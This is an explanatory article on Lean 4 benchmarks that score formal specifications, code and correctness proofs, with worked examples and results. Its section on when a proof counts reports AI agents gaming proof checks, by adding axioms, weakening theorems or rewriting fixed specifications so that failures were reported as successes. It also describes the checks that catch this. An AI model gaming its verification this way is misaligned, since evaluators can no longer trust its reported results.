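# Lean 4 benchmarks that score specifications, code and correctness proofs separately

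## The three parts of a verified Lean program and the benchmarks that test them

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. A test suite runs the program on a few inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification permits. Engineers have mostly reserved formal verification for systems where failure would be very serious, because it takes so much work. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 person-years for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a full correctness proof.

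A verified program has three parts: a specification, which formally states what the program must do; an implementation, which is the executable code; and a correctness proof, which shows that the implementation meets the specification on every permitted input. Language models can attempt all three, and between June 2024 and May 2025 researchers published four benchmarks (miniCodeProps, FVAPPS, CLEVER and VERINA) that measure how well they do so in Lean 4, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Scoring the parts separately helps show where a model fails. A single overall score would not distinguish a model that writes good code but cannot prove anything about it from one that misreads the task from the start, because neither produces a verified program.

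### Lean as a programming language and a proof assistant

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Lean is a functional programming language, whose programs are built from functions that compute values from other values. It is also a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof that a person writes in formal notation. Much of Lean's growth has come from mathematics, but it also has industrial users. *miniCodeProps* (Lohn and Welleck, 2024) mentions Amazon's Cedar, a language for authorization policies, as a system with properties verified in Lean.

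An idea called "propositions as types" joins the two roles. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 5, for instance, has the type `Nat`, for natural numbers. A proposition such as "k is less than 5" is also a type, and its members are its proofs. Proving the proposition means constructing a member, much as a programmer constructs a value of type `Nat` for a function to return. An implication "P implies Q" is a type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* illustrates this with the statement "p implies that q implies p", whose proof is a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the proof of p. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that its type matches the proposition.

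The kernel does this checking. It is a deliberately small part of Lean that, according to the Lean reference manual, only checks finished proof terms. People rarely write those terms by hand. Instead they write tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. Imperial College London's *Formalising Mathematics* gives a two-line example in which `h1` is a proof of P, `h2` is a proof that P implies Q, and the goal is Q. The tactic `apply h2 at h1` turns `h1` into a proof of Q, and `exact h1` uses it to close the goal. The resulting proof term is essentially `h2 h1`, a function applied to its argument. Since every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks, a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. A language model's proof is likewise valid if the kernel accepts its term, no matter how the model found the proof or how odd it looks.

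Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof is `sorry`. A file that contains it still compiles, with a warning, because Lean treats the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it also reveals gaps in the lemmas the theorem uses. Benchmarks use `sorry` to mark the parts a model must fill in, and count an answer that still contains it as a failure.

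Mathlib is the large community library of formalised mathematics. A prover can use its lemmas, and those in Lean's standard library, instead of starting from the axioms each time, but only if it can find them and recall their exact names.

In verifiers such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs), the programmer annotates the code with assertions and loop invariants, and an automatic solver such as Z3 tries to prove the resulting goals. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between automation and trust, since Dafny users have to rely on a very large solver with a history of bugs, while Lean users rely on a small kernel. But Lean also has automation, such as the `grind` tactic, which the Lean Language Reference's *Bigger Examples* shows combining case splits with integer arithmetic.

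### The removeElement problem, line by line

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces its benchmark with a problem called `removeElement`, chosen because it is easy to show on a page. The problem includes every part of a verified program, though the benchmark also contains much harder ones.

It opens with a description in ordinary English: given an array of integers and an index, remove the element at that index, leave everything before it alone, and move everything after it one place to the left. Next comes the function, whose first line gives its inputs and the type of its output:

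```lean
def removeElement (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (h_precond : removeElement_pre s k) : Array Int
```

Here `s` is the array and `k` is the index, a natural number and so never negative. Because Lean treats propositions as types, a function can take a proof as an argument. The caller must supply `h_precond`, a proof that `s` and `k` satisfy the precondition. The function body is a single library call, `s.eraseIdx! k`, which deletes the entry at position `k`.

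The precondition states which inputs the function has to handle (in a real file it comes before the function, since Lean reads definitions in order):

```lean
def removeElement_pre (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) : Prop := k < s.size
```

Lean counts positions from zero, so an array of five elements has legal indices 0 to 4. The condition also excludes the empty array, which has no legal index.

The postcondition relates the inputs to the result, `res`. It joins these claims with "and":

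- `res.size = s.size - 1`: the result is one element shorter than the input.
- `∀ i, i < k → res[i]! = s[i]!`: at every position before `k`, the result agrees with the input.
- `∀ i, i < res.size → i ≥ k → res[i]! = s[i + 1]!`: from position `k` onwards, each entry of the result is the entry that stood one place further right.

Together, these clauses fix the length and every entry of the result, so each permitted input has exactly one acceptable output. They define what counts as a correct deletion without explaining how to perform it.

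A theorem then states that the code meets the specification. Its conclusion is `removeElement_post s k (removeElement s k h_precond) h_precond`, which means that the function's output satisfies the postcondition for every array, every index and every proof that the index is in range. The published example has `sorry` in place of the proof. Ye and colleagues wrote proofs for 46 of their 189 problems as a quality check, but the benchmark does not need them, because Lean can check a model's proof without a reference proof. A good part of the argument for this problem is already in Lean's standard library, as a lemma in *Init.Data.List.Nat.Erase*. After position i of a list is deleted, position j holds the old entry j if j is smaller than i, and the old entry j + 1 otherwise. The two index clauses state the same fact for arrays.

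The tests come last, and all use the array `#[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The positive test sets `k` to 2 and expects `#[1, 2, 4, 5]`. The negative tests contain mistakes that the specification should reject. An index of 5 violates the precondition. The output `#[1, 2, 4]` is too short, `#[2, 2, 4, 5]` changes an element before the index, and `#[1, 2, 4, 4]` has the wrong last element.

The evaluation code for the same problem includes a subtler wrong answer, `#[1, 2, 3, 5]`, again with `k` equal to 2. This is the array one gets by deleting index 3 instead of index 2, a common off-by-one error. It has the right length, 4, and correctly holds 1 and 2 at positions 0 and 1. The output fails because it violates one clause of the postcondition at position 2. That clause requires the entry from position 3 of the input, which is 4, but the output has 3 there.

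VERINA problems have a median of 5 positive and 12 negative tests. The positive tests check model-written code, and both kinds help judge a model-written specification against the benchmark's reference specification.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Once the kernel accepts a proof of the `removeElement` theorem, the function's result is guaranteed to satisfy the postcondition for every array and every legal index. No number of passing tests could establish that. The guarantee covers the function as Lean's logic defines it, so anyone who runs the compiled program also relies on the compiler.

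Lean does not check whether the postcondition expresses what the person wanted. Suppose the postcondition omitted the clause about positions from `k` onwards. A function that ignores `k` and always drops the last element would then meet the specification, because its output is one shorter than the input and everything before `k` is unchanged. On the example it would return `#[1, 2, 3, 4]`, which does not match the English description. Lean would still accept the correctness proof, since the theorem as stated is true.

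More careful checking does not help with this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks and separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. The strictest check, for high-risk cases, uses a tool called `comparator`, which builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the same statement as a trusted file, and replays it through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both. Even this check assumes that the trusted statement contains no human error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, as models make verification easier, people should spend less effort reviewing code and more reviewing specifications.

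### The four benchmarks

The benchmarks differ mainly in how many of these parts they give the model. miniCodeProps supplies everything except the proof. *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) introduces FVAPPS, which is built from programming puzzles and asks the model to write both the code and the proof. CLEVER starts from the English description and asks for all three parts, while VERINA lets the experimenter choose which parts to withhold.

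| Benchmark | Date | Size and source of problems | What the model is given | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniCodeProps, by Lohn and Welleck | June 2024 | 201 theorems, translated by hand from Tons of Inductive Programs, a Haskell collection | Code and a theorem about it | A proof |
| FVAPPS, by Dougherty and Mehta | February 2025 | 4,715 samples from APPS, a set of interview and contest puzzles; 1,083 passed every quality check | Description, function signature and theorem statements | The function and a proof of each theorem |
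| CLEVER, by Thakur and colleagues | May 2025 | 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks | Description and function signature; the reference specification stays hidden while the model writes its own | A specification, a proof that it is equivalent to the reference, an implementation, and a proof that this meets the reference |
| VERINA, by Ye and colleagues | May 2025 | 189 problems: 108 from two Dafny collections, 81 from students' coursework | Description and function signature, plus reference code or specification, depending on the task | Code, specification or proof, singly or in combination |

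The word "specification" means different things in these rows. A miniCodeProps theorem usually states one fact about the code, for example that the size of a balanced tree is odd, so a proof certifies only that fact and not the program's whole behaviour. FVAPPS attaches several theorems to each function, with a median of four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them by converting Python tests into Lean, and some are too weak to determine the right answer. The specifications in CLEVER and VERINA are meant to capture the full task, and people wrote or checked each one by hand. These differences largely explain the benchmarks' sizes, because an automated pipeline can produce thousands of problems, while careful specification is slow. Lohn and Welleck also kept miniCodeProps small because evaluating a prover takes many model calls per theorem and becomes too expensive on a large set.

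Most results on these benchmarks come as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves within k attempts. When Lohn and Welleck report pass@32, they have a model write 32 candidate proofs of a theorem and count it as solved if Lean accepts at least one. The usual way to estimate the figure is to draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k samples contains a correct one:

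pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. With 5 samples of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 0.7. Ye and colleagues draw 5 samples per problem and mostly report pass@1, which is then simply the average share of correct samples.

A high k is more defensible for proofs than for specifications. Lean can identify the one good proof among 32, so a user with enough computing time can discard the rest. A user with 32 candidate specifications and no reference to compare them with has no similar way to find a good one.

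The meaning of k varies between experiments. In some of the VERINA experiments, k is the number of revision rounds, in which the model uses Lean's error messages to repair its previous proof, so the attempts are no longer independent. Thakur and colleagues use pass@k-seconds for CLEVER, where k is a time limit and the model may retry each step until time runs out. Dougherty and Mehta instead limit the number of attempts to 25 for each function and 50 for each theorem.

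## Proving properties of code that is already written

The proof stage is the easiest of the three to score separately, because Lean can check a proof without a reference answer. The benchmark supplies the code and a formal statement about it, and the model supplies the proof. If the statement is true, any failure comes from the model's proof. miniCodeProps tests only this stage, and VERINA includes it as a task called ProofGen.

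### A proof by induction on a list

Most of the programs in miniCodeProps are recursive, so most of the proofs use induction. One of its functions, `ins`, inserts a number into a list just before the first element that exceeds it:

```lean
def ins : Nat → List Nat → List Nat
  | n, [] => [n]
  | n, x :: xs => if n < x then n :: x :: xs else x :: ins n xs
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, and `x :: xs` is a list with first element `x` and remaining elements `xs`. To insert 3 into `[1, 5]`, the function compares 3 with 1, keeps the 1 in front, and inserts 3 into `[5]`. Since 3 is less than 5, the result is `[1, 3, 5]`.

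The property to prove is that insertion makes a list exactly one element longer. Lohn and Welleck print a correct proof by GPT-4. The version below uses slightly different tactics but follows the same argument:

```lean
theorem ins_length (n : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    (ins n xs).length = xs.length + 1 := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [ins]
  | cons y ys ih =>
    by_cases h : n < y
    · simp [ins, h]
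    · simp [ins, h, ih]
```

The `induction` tactic splits the goal into two cases. In the `nil` case the list is empty, so `ins` returns `[n]`, and the claim reduces to 1 = 0 + 1. The `simp` tactic, which simplifies a goal using known equations, proves this when given the definition of `ins`.

In the `cons` case the list is `y :: ys`, and Lean adds an induction hypothesis, `ih`, which states the property for the shorter list `ys`. The goal is now to show that `ins n (y :: ys)` has two more elements than `ys`. The definition of `ins` branches on whether `n < y`, so the proof has to branch too, using `by_cases`. If `n < y`, the result is `n :: y :: ys`, which has two more elements than `ys`. Otherwise the result is `y :: ins n ys`, and the proof needs `ih` to show that `ins n ys` has one more element than `ys`. The `y` at the front adds the second.

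That proof needs nothing beyond the definition of `ins`. A sorting function built from `ins` is harder:

```lean
def isort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => ins x (isort xs)
```

Suppose the task is to prove that `isort` keeps the length of its input. Induction again gives an easy empty case. In the other case, the goal is that `ins x (isort xs)` has one more element than `xs`, while the induction hypothesis says only that `isort xs` is as long as `xs`. The hypothesis does not match the goal, because `ins x` stands in the way. Unfolding the definition of `ins` does not help either, since Lean cannot tell whether `isort xs` is empty. The proof needs a separate fact about `ins` that holds for any list, which is exactly `ins_length`:

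```lean
theorem isort_length (xs : List Nat) : (isort xs).length = xs.length := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [isort]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [isort, ins_length, ih]
```

`ins_length` is a helper lemma. A model given only the two functions and the statement about `isort` has to find the lemma, state it correctly and prove it by a separate induction.

Sometimes the hard part is choosing the induction hypothesis. Another miniCodeProps theorem concerns `zip`, which pairs up the elements of two lists. It states that zipping `xs` with the concatenation of `ys` and `zs` gives the same result as zipping the first part of `xs` with `ys`, zipping the rest with `zs`, and joining the two. Each step of an induction on `ys` removes the first element of both `ys` and `xs`, so the hypothesis has to hold for the tail of `xs`. An ordinary induction gives it only for `xs` itself, and the proof gets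 stuck. GPT-4 avoided this by writing `induction ys generalizing xs`, which makes the hypothesis cover every possible `xs`.

Helper lemmas can be much longer than the program being verified. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) examines one CLEVER problem whose code, a single expression, joins the numbers from 0 to n with spaces. The specification requires that splitting the output at its spaces give back those numbers in order. The proof therefore has to show that splitting undoes joining whenever no piece contains a space, and that a number written in decimal never contains one. Lean's core library has no such theorem for strings, and its string splitter works on byte positions, which the proof must first relate to lists of characters. The proof by the paper's system, CoCo-Prover, takes 191 lines and uses 9 helper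 lemmas. The longest lemma, at 55 lines, shows that the byte-level splitter agrees with a simpler one. Two other agents proved the same theorem with 8 and 13 helpers, so the need for many helpers is not specific to CoCo-Prover.

### miniCodeProps and its results in 2024

miniCodeProps draws on Tons of Inductive Programs, a Haskell collection used to test automatic provers on induction. Lohn and Welleck left out files that were mainly about mathematics and translated three of the others into Lean. The theorems come from 95 functions, most of which work on linked lists and the rest on natural numbers, binary trees and heaps. Each theorem includes the text of every definition it depends on, so a model does not have to search a large project for them. Lohn and Welleck describe proving such theorems as a minimum level of competence for a prover. They compare it to an interview question for a software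 engineer, who will spend most of the job in a large codebase but should still be able to solve a small self-contained problem.

The theorems are sorted into three groups by difficulty. The easy group, called medley, contains intuitive facts about lists, trees and numbers. For example, if `ys` is not empty, the last element of `xs` followed by `ys` is the last element of `ys`. Proving such a theorem typically takes one induction and one or two facts from the library.

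The medium group contains 28 lemmas about termination. Lean by default requires a proof that each recursive function stops on every input, because a definition such as f(n) = f(n) + 1 would otherwise make it possible to prove that 0 = 1. For `ins`, Lean finds the proof itself, since the function calls itself on a shorter part of its input. Heapsort is less obvious. A heap in the benchmark has a top element `x` and two branches, `p` and `q`. To turn it into a list, the program outputs `x`, merges the branches, and repeats the procedure on the merged heap. That heap is newly built and not a part of the old one, so Lean needs this lemma:

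```lean
lemma numElem_merge_branches_lt (p q : MyHeap) (x : Nat) :
    numElem (hmerge p q) < numElem (MyHeap.node p x q)
```

The old heap has 1 + |p| + |q| elements. If merging preserves the number of elements, the new heap has |p| + |q|, and simple arithmetic finishes the proof. The fact about merging is another lemma. The 28 lemmas support termination proofs for four functions, and some of the lemmas took a person hours to prove.

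The hard group contains theorems about nine sorting algorithms, including two heapsorts that merge their heaps differently. For each algorithm, a model has to prove, among other things, that the output is sorted, has the same length as the input, is a permutation of it, and equals the output of insertion sort. The statements are short, but the algorithms are unusual, and each proof has to follow how its algorithm works.

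Lohn and Welleck give two inconsistent breakdowns of the 201 theorems. By subject, they list 110 medley, 28 termination and 63 sorting theorems, but their results cover 86 medley theorems and 115 others. The dataset fits the second count, since its medley theorems are named `prop_1` to `prop_86`. With 28 termination lemmas, that leaves 87 sorting theorems.

They tested three methods. In the first, GPT-4o made 32 attempts at a complete proof of each theorem. The second added two rounds of revision. GPT-4o received its 32 failed attempts in a single prompt and wrote 16 new ones, then received those 16 and wrote 16 more. In a small trial, this worked better than 64 independent attempts. The third method used ntp-ctx-1.3B, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on proof steps from Mathlib. The model proposed one tactic at a time, Lean ran the tactic and returned the new goal, and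 a search program continued from the most promising partial proof.

| Method, 2024 | Medley (86) | Termination and sorting (115) | All (201) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 32 complete proofs | 65 (75.6%) | 5 (4.3%) | 70 (34.8%) |
| GPT-4o, with two rounds of revision | 67 (77.9%) | 8 (7.0%) | 75 (37.3%) |
| ntp-ctx-1.3B, one tactic at a time | 62 (72.1%) | 10 (8.7%) | 72 (35.8%) |

Lohn and Welleck report termination and sorting only as a combined figure, so their results cannot show whether the group they call hard was harder than the medium one. The combined figure is still clearly lower than the one for the medley theorems. The provers of 2024 could manage a short induction, but rarely a proof that needed a chain of lemmas. In one failed attempt on heapsort, for example, GPT-4 invoked two relevant lemmas but left dots where their arguments should be, under the comment "Placeholder for specific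 heaps", and then never used the lemmas. It also tried to generalise the induction over the type of heaps, which Lean does not allow.

The experiment does not separate the effect of training from the effect of the proving method. The small model that outperformed GPT-4o had been trained for the task, but it also received Lean's response to every step, while GPT-4o wrote each proof without feedback on how the goal changed. The difference on the harder theorems is also small, ten against five. Lohn and Welleck take the result as encouragement to train models on verification proofs.

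### VERINA's proof task in 2025

In ProofGen the model receives the English description, the function signature, the reference code and the reference specification, and has to prove that the code meets the specification. The proof has to establish every clause of the postcondition, which is more than most miniCodeProps theorems require. Ye and colleagues showed each model two solved examples and a template with a marked gap for the proof. In the prompt, they advised the model to unfold the definitions of the code and specification when necessary, and forbade "cheat codes like 'sorry'".

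OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of the ten general-purpose models, at 4.9 percent in one attempt, or about nine of 189 problems. Proofs were generally harder for the models than code or specifications. Specialised provers and repeated repair with Lean's error messages did better, but still left most problems unproved.

GPT-4o had proved three quarters of the theorems in the medley group a year earlier, but it had 32 attempts at each. The o3 figure is for a single attempt, so the contrast between the two results is smaller than it looks.

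Some of the VERINA theorems were also easier to prove than the low success rates suggest. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried several provers on VERINA's reference code and specifications. The provers exposed errors in the specification or code of six problems, leaving 183 sound ones. Lean's `grind` tactic, which uses no language model, proved 33 of these (18 percent), all but two of them from the easier part of the benchmark. The set-ups differ, so the comparison with o3 is rough, but routine automation could prove at least some of the theorems that general models usually missed in 2025. Proving agents have since proved many more, and Yao and colleagues report proofs for all 189 problems.

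The six faulty problems show why a proof task needs a correct statement. If the code does not meet the specification, the theorem is false and no prover can produce a valid proof. A benchmark that counts such a problem as an ordinary failure understates its provers' ability.

### When a proof counts

A file that compiles does not necessarily contain a proof of the theorem in question. Rejecting `sorry` closes only the most obvious loophole. Another is to assume the conclusion:

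```lean
axiom length_fact (n : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    (ins n xs).length = xs.length + 1

theorem ins_length (n : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    (ins n xs).length = xs.length + 1 := length_fact n xs
```

This compiles without a warning and contains no `sorry`. Lean lets users add axioms because mathematicians sometimes want to explore what follows from an assumption, and the kernel checks only that the proof follows from the file's assumptions.

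A model can also change what it has to prove. If it adds the hypothesis `xs = []` to `ins_length`, only the trivial case remains. Or it can leave the theorem unchanged and edit a definition the theorem uses. If it redefines `ins n xs` as `n :: xs`, which puts the number at the front, the theorem about length becomes trivial. Replacing the postcondition of `removeElement` with `True` would have the same effect. A checker therefore has to confirm that the file has no gaps, that it adds no axioms, and that the theorem and the definitions it depends on are unchanged.

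How easily a model can change the theorem or specification it is given depends on how it submits its answer. In VERINA's template the model fills in a gap, so it has no direct way to rewrite the theorem around it. Agents usually work on a whole file. Sosso and colleagues ran three agents on CLEVER, whose evaluation program assembles a new file from the model's parts and tests whether it compiles and is free of `sorry`. In early runs one of the models, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove or rewriting a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Kimi also sometimes deleted the tags that separate the sections of the file, which had the opposite effect because the evaluation program treats a section without its tags as `sorry`.

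Sosso and colleagues responded with a check that ran before Kimi could report its result. It compared the fixed sections with the originals and looked for new axioms and redeclared signatures. If Kimi had altered the fixed text, the check restored it, reported the violation and let Kimi continue. After three unsuccessful retries, it recorded a failure.

Yao and colleagues observed similar behaviour in general coding agents, which closed hard goals with an axiom or weakened the theorem. They chose to review the file after the run had ended, and applied the same five checks to their own system and to every competitor:

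1. They compile the file again and reject it if a target theorem still has a gap. This covers `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, and search tactics such as `apply?` that can leave a gap behind.
2. They compare each theorem with the benchmark's original, both as text and by processing it again in the benchmark's own environment.
3. They ask Lean which axioms each proof depends on and reject any that the benchmark's environment does not already contain.
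4. They have OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6-Sol, read every remaining proof beside the original statement and report hidden gaps or proofs that only appear to establish it. A person re-examines whatever it flags.
5. They inspect a random sample of the accepted proofs by hand.

Comparing the theorem's text would not catch the redefined `ins`, because the wording stays the same. Processing the statement again with the original definitions does catch it. The axiom check has to allow standard axioms such as the axiom of choice, because many ordinary Lean proofs depend on them.

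If a proof has no gaps or added axioms, and its theorem and definitions are unchanged, Lean's kernel has in principle already established that it is valid. The Codex review and manual audit mainly guard against mistakes in the mechanical checks. They may also reveal a theorem that is vacuously true, such as one whose precondition no input satisfies. A proof of such a theorem is valid, so the fix belongs in the specification.

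## Writing code to a given specification

A model that writes both the code and the proof can affect how hard the theorem is to prove through its choice of program, which it cannot do when the code is fixed. A specification for this task has to be strong enough to rule out wrong programs, and it should not contain a finished program that the model can copy. Many FVAPPS theorems are too weak to rule out wrong programs. CLEVER uses handwritten specifications, and VERINA uses specifications that were each manually reviewed and edited, partly to avoid that weakness and partly to prevent copying.

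### How FVAPPS turns puzzles into theorems

APPS, the collection from which FVAPPS was built, consists largely of puzzles from CodeForces and LeetCode. Each puzzle has an English description, a difficulty rating, correct solutions in Python, and a few inputs with their expected outputs, but no formal specification. Dougherty and Mehta generated the specifications with a five-stage pipeline in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the writing and ordinary software checked the results.

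1. The pipeline puts a puzzle's tests and one of its Python solutions into a single file with a uniform layout.
2. Sonnet writes property-based tests in Python. A unit test checks one fixed input, while a property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a property, such as "the answer is never negative", holds for all of them.
3. Sonnet converts these properties into Lean theorems, with `sorry` in place of the function body and the proofs. Lean checks that the statements are well formed.
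4. Sonnet translates the Python solution into Lean, and the translation has to pass the puzzle's unit tests, which a parser has converted into Lean as well.
5. Plausible, a property-based testing tool for Lean, looks for inputs on which the translated solution violates a theorem. The pipeline discards any theorem that fails.

When a check failed, the pipeline sent the error message back to Sonnet for another attempt, up to five times in the early stages and ten times in the fourth. All 4,715 samples passed the third stage, 2,089 passed the fourth, and 1,083 passed all five.

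For those 1,083 samples, at least one Lean program passes the unit tests, and random testing found no input on which it violates the theorems. The theorems are therefore probably true of a correct solution. But the extra checks favour easy puzzles, since a sample could pass the fourth stage only if Sonnet could write its code in Lean. Dougherty and Mehta acknowledge this, describing the definitions in these subsets as somehow "easy".

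Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were tested on about 100 randomly chosen samples with 406 theorems in total. Neither model could prove all of a sample's theorems at once, so each wrote the function first and then attempted the theorems one at a time, using Lean's error messages to revise its work. Sonnet completed the function for all but seven samples and proved 121 theorems (30 percent). Gemini completed 71 functions and proved 74 theorems (18 percent).

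Dougherty and Mehta sorted the successful proofs by hand, looking at the first two theorems of each sample. They classed only 9 of Sonnet's roughly 50 proofs and 5 of Gemini's 26 as nontrivial. Ten of Sonnet's proofs showed that a natural number is at least zero, which is true of every natural number. Twelve dealt only with the easy branch of an `if`, and six amounted to unit tests. Another six were spurious, because of a bug or because the proof covered a single value when the theorem should have covered all values.

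Dougherty and Mehta's figures give little support to their suggestion that the models did somewhat better on the samples that had passed the extra checks. Sonnet succeeded on 59 percent of samples in both groups (41 of 69 without the checks and 19 of 32 with them). Gemini succeeded on 41 percent without them and 47 percent with them, a small difference for so few samples.

Sonnet's coding style also made the proofs harder. The model often used Lean's notation for imperative programs, in which a loop updates variables step by step. This notation hides the recursive structure that a proof by induction follows, so a correct loop can be much harder to verify than a recursive function that gives the same answers.

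### A function that always returns 0

In sample 23 of FVAPPS, `solve_elections`, a candidate wants every voter's vote. Voter i will vote for the candidate for p_i coins, or for free once m_i other voters are doing so. The task is to find the smallest total payment. Suppose there are two voters, with prices of 5 and 3 coins, and each will vote for free once the other does. The candidate can buy the cheaper vote for 3 coins and get the other for free, so the answer is 3.

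The sample has four theorems about the function's result:

- The result is at least 0.
- The result is at most the sum of all the prices.
- If m_i is 0 for every voter, the result is 0.
- For a single voter with m = 0 and a price of 5, the result is 0.

A correct solution satisfies all of them. As Thakur and colleagues point out, so does this function:

```lean
def solve_elections (n : Nat) (voters : List (Nat × Nat)) : Nat := 0
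```

Each of the four proofs takes one line, but the function ignores the voters and returns 0 in the two-voter example, where the correct answer is 3. None of the theorems requires a result above zero. The non-negativity theorem holds for any function that returns a natural number, and the theorem about a single voter is a special case of the one about voters who need no followers.

Solving the puzzle properly took far more work. Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours for this sample. The person spent all of that time on the function, which needed termination proofs for two recursive helpers, and completed no correctness proofs. Sonnet wrote a function that searches through groups of voters, but could not prove in 100 rounds that its result never exceeds the sum of the prices. For the constant function, the same theorem follows directly from the library fact that 0 is at most any natural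 number. A benchmark that scores only the theorems therefore rewards a model for returning a constant instead of trying to solve the puzzle.

The pipeline's later stages cannot detect this problem because they test whether the theorems are true of a correct program, and weak theorems pass that test easily. Finding weak theorems requires checking that the specification rejects wrong answers, as VERINA's negative tests do. A partial remedy that takes less work would be to also run the puzzle's unit tests on the submitted function, since the constant function would fail any test with a nonzero answer.

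It is unclear how many FVAPPS samples have such a trivial solution. Thakur and colleagues call the specifications "often easily hackable", but they give only this one example and no count. The large share of trivial theorems among those Sonnet proved suggests that the weakness is common. But one strong theorem in a sample is enough to rule out a trivial program, however weak the others are. Dougherty and Mehta themselves warn that a sample's theorems may not cover every desired property, and that some may be vacuous.

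### Specifications that contain the algorithm

A specification can describe the task completely and still be a poor test of coding, if it includes the algorithm. Thakur and colleagues illustrate this with the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence that starts with 0 and 1 and in which every later number is the sum of the two before it. The core of one possible specification is:

```lean
match n with
| 0 => result = 0
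| 1 => result = 1
| n' + 2 => result = implementation n' + implementation (n' + 1)
```

This specification is correct, but it is also nearly a program, a problem called specification leakage. If a model deletes `result =` and replaces `implementation` with the name of its own function, it has a working recursive definition. The proof then takes little more than unfolding the two definitions and checking that they match.

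In CLEVER's problem 72, the task is to return `true` exactly when a list `q` is a palindrome (it reads the same in both directions) and its sum is at most `w`. When the specification stated that condition in one line, GPT-4o used the same line as its code, and a short proof by unfolding and simplification succeeded.

Leakage spoils the measurement, because a model can succeed without working out how to solve the problem. It also makes the proof less useful, since a proof helps a user most when the specification is easier to check than the code. If the two are almost identical, a mistake in the algorithm may appear in both, and the proof will still succeed.

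Thakur and colleagues' remedy is to write specifications as what they call non-computable propositions, which use quantifiers and logical connectives and which Lean cannot settle just by running them. Their second Fibonacci specification defines a relation between a position and a value:

```lean
inductive fibonacci_non_computable : ℕ → ℕ → Prop
| base0 : fibonacci_non_computable 0 0
| base1 : fibonacci_non_computable 1 1
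| step : ∀ n f₁ f₂,
    fibonacci_non_computable n f₁ →
    fibonacci_non_computable (n + 1) f₂ →
    fibonacci_non_computable (n + 2) (f₁ + f₂)
```

The rules `base0` and `base1` put the value 0 at position 0 and the value 1 at position 1. If position n has the value f₁ and position n + 1 has the value f₂, the `step` rule gives position n + 2 the value f₁ + f₂. The specification requires the function's result for n to be a value that these rules assign to n. Lean cannot execute this definition to find the value at position 10. Someone has to propose a value and prove that the rules assign it to that position.

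CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification in this style and another 15 reviewing each other's work, or more than 100 hours for the 161 problems. Some problems took over an hour. Problem 160, for example, asks for the value of an arithmetic expression given as a list of numbers and a list of operators. Python can solve it with the built-in function `eval`, but Lean has no equivalent, so the annotators had to define evaluation through several layers of inductive rules.

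The remedy does not work at all for some problems. The MD5 checksum is a fixed sequence of operations on the bits of its input, and the only way to specify it is to describe those operations. Thakur and colleagues found no popular Lean hashing library to refer to, and left the problem out.

Ye and colleagues required that VERINA's reference specifications not be directly usable as code. One problem, `addTwoNumbers`, represents numbers as lists of digits in reverse order and asks for their sum in the same format. Its specification includes a function that converts a list of digits into a number, and requires the result to represent the sum of the two inputs, with valid digits and no leading zeros. The specification has no function for converting a number back into digits, so the model has to work out for itself how to produce the answer.

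### Whether non-computability prevents copying

Thakur and colleagues claim that non-computable specifications eliminate leakage. Their own examples suggest otherwise. The rules in the second Fibonacci specification correspond one for one to the lines of a recursive program:

```lean
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | n + 2 => fib n + fib (n + 1)

theorem fib_spec : ∀ n, fibonacci_non_computable n (fib n)
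  | 0 => .base0
  | 1 => .base1
  | n + 2 => .step n (fib n) (fib (n + 1)) (fib_spec n) (fib_spec (n + 1))
```

The proof applies `base0`, `base1` and `step` in the same order as the function's cases. A model that recognises the pattern can transcribe the program and the proof from the specification. The new form requires the model to turn a relation into a function, which is more than copying text, but the specification still shows exactly how to compute the answer.

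The rewritten specification for the palindrome problem has a more serious fault. In place of the one-line condition, it makes four statements about `result`:

```lean
(result → List.Palindrome q) ∧
(result → List.sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ List.Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

GPT-4o's code for this version compared `q` with its reverse instead of repeating the specification, and its proof failed. Thakur and colleagues present this as evidence that the new form makes models reason, but one response from one model does not show that copying is impossible. The new specification still contains `List.Palindrome q` and `List.sum q ≤ w`, and GPT-4o's earlier program, which joined exactly those two conditions, satisfies it too. Lean can also evaluate both conditions for a given list, so the specification is hardly non-computable by Thakur and colleagues' own definition.

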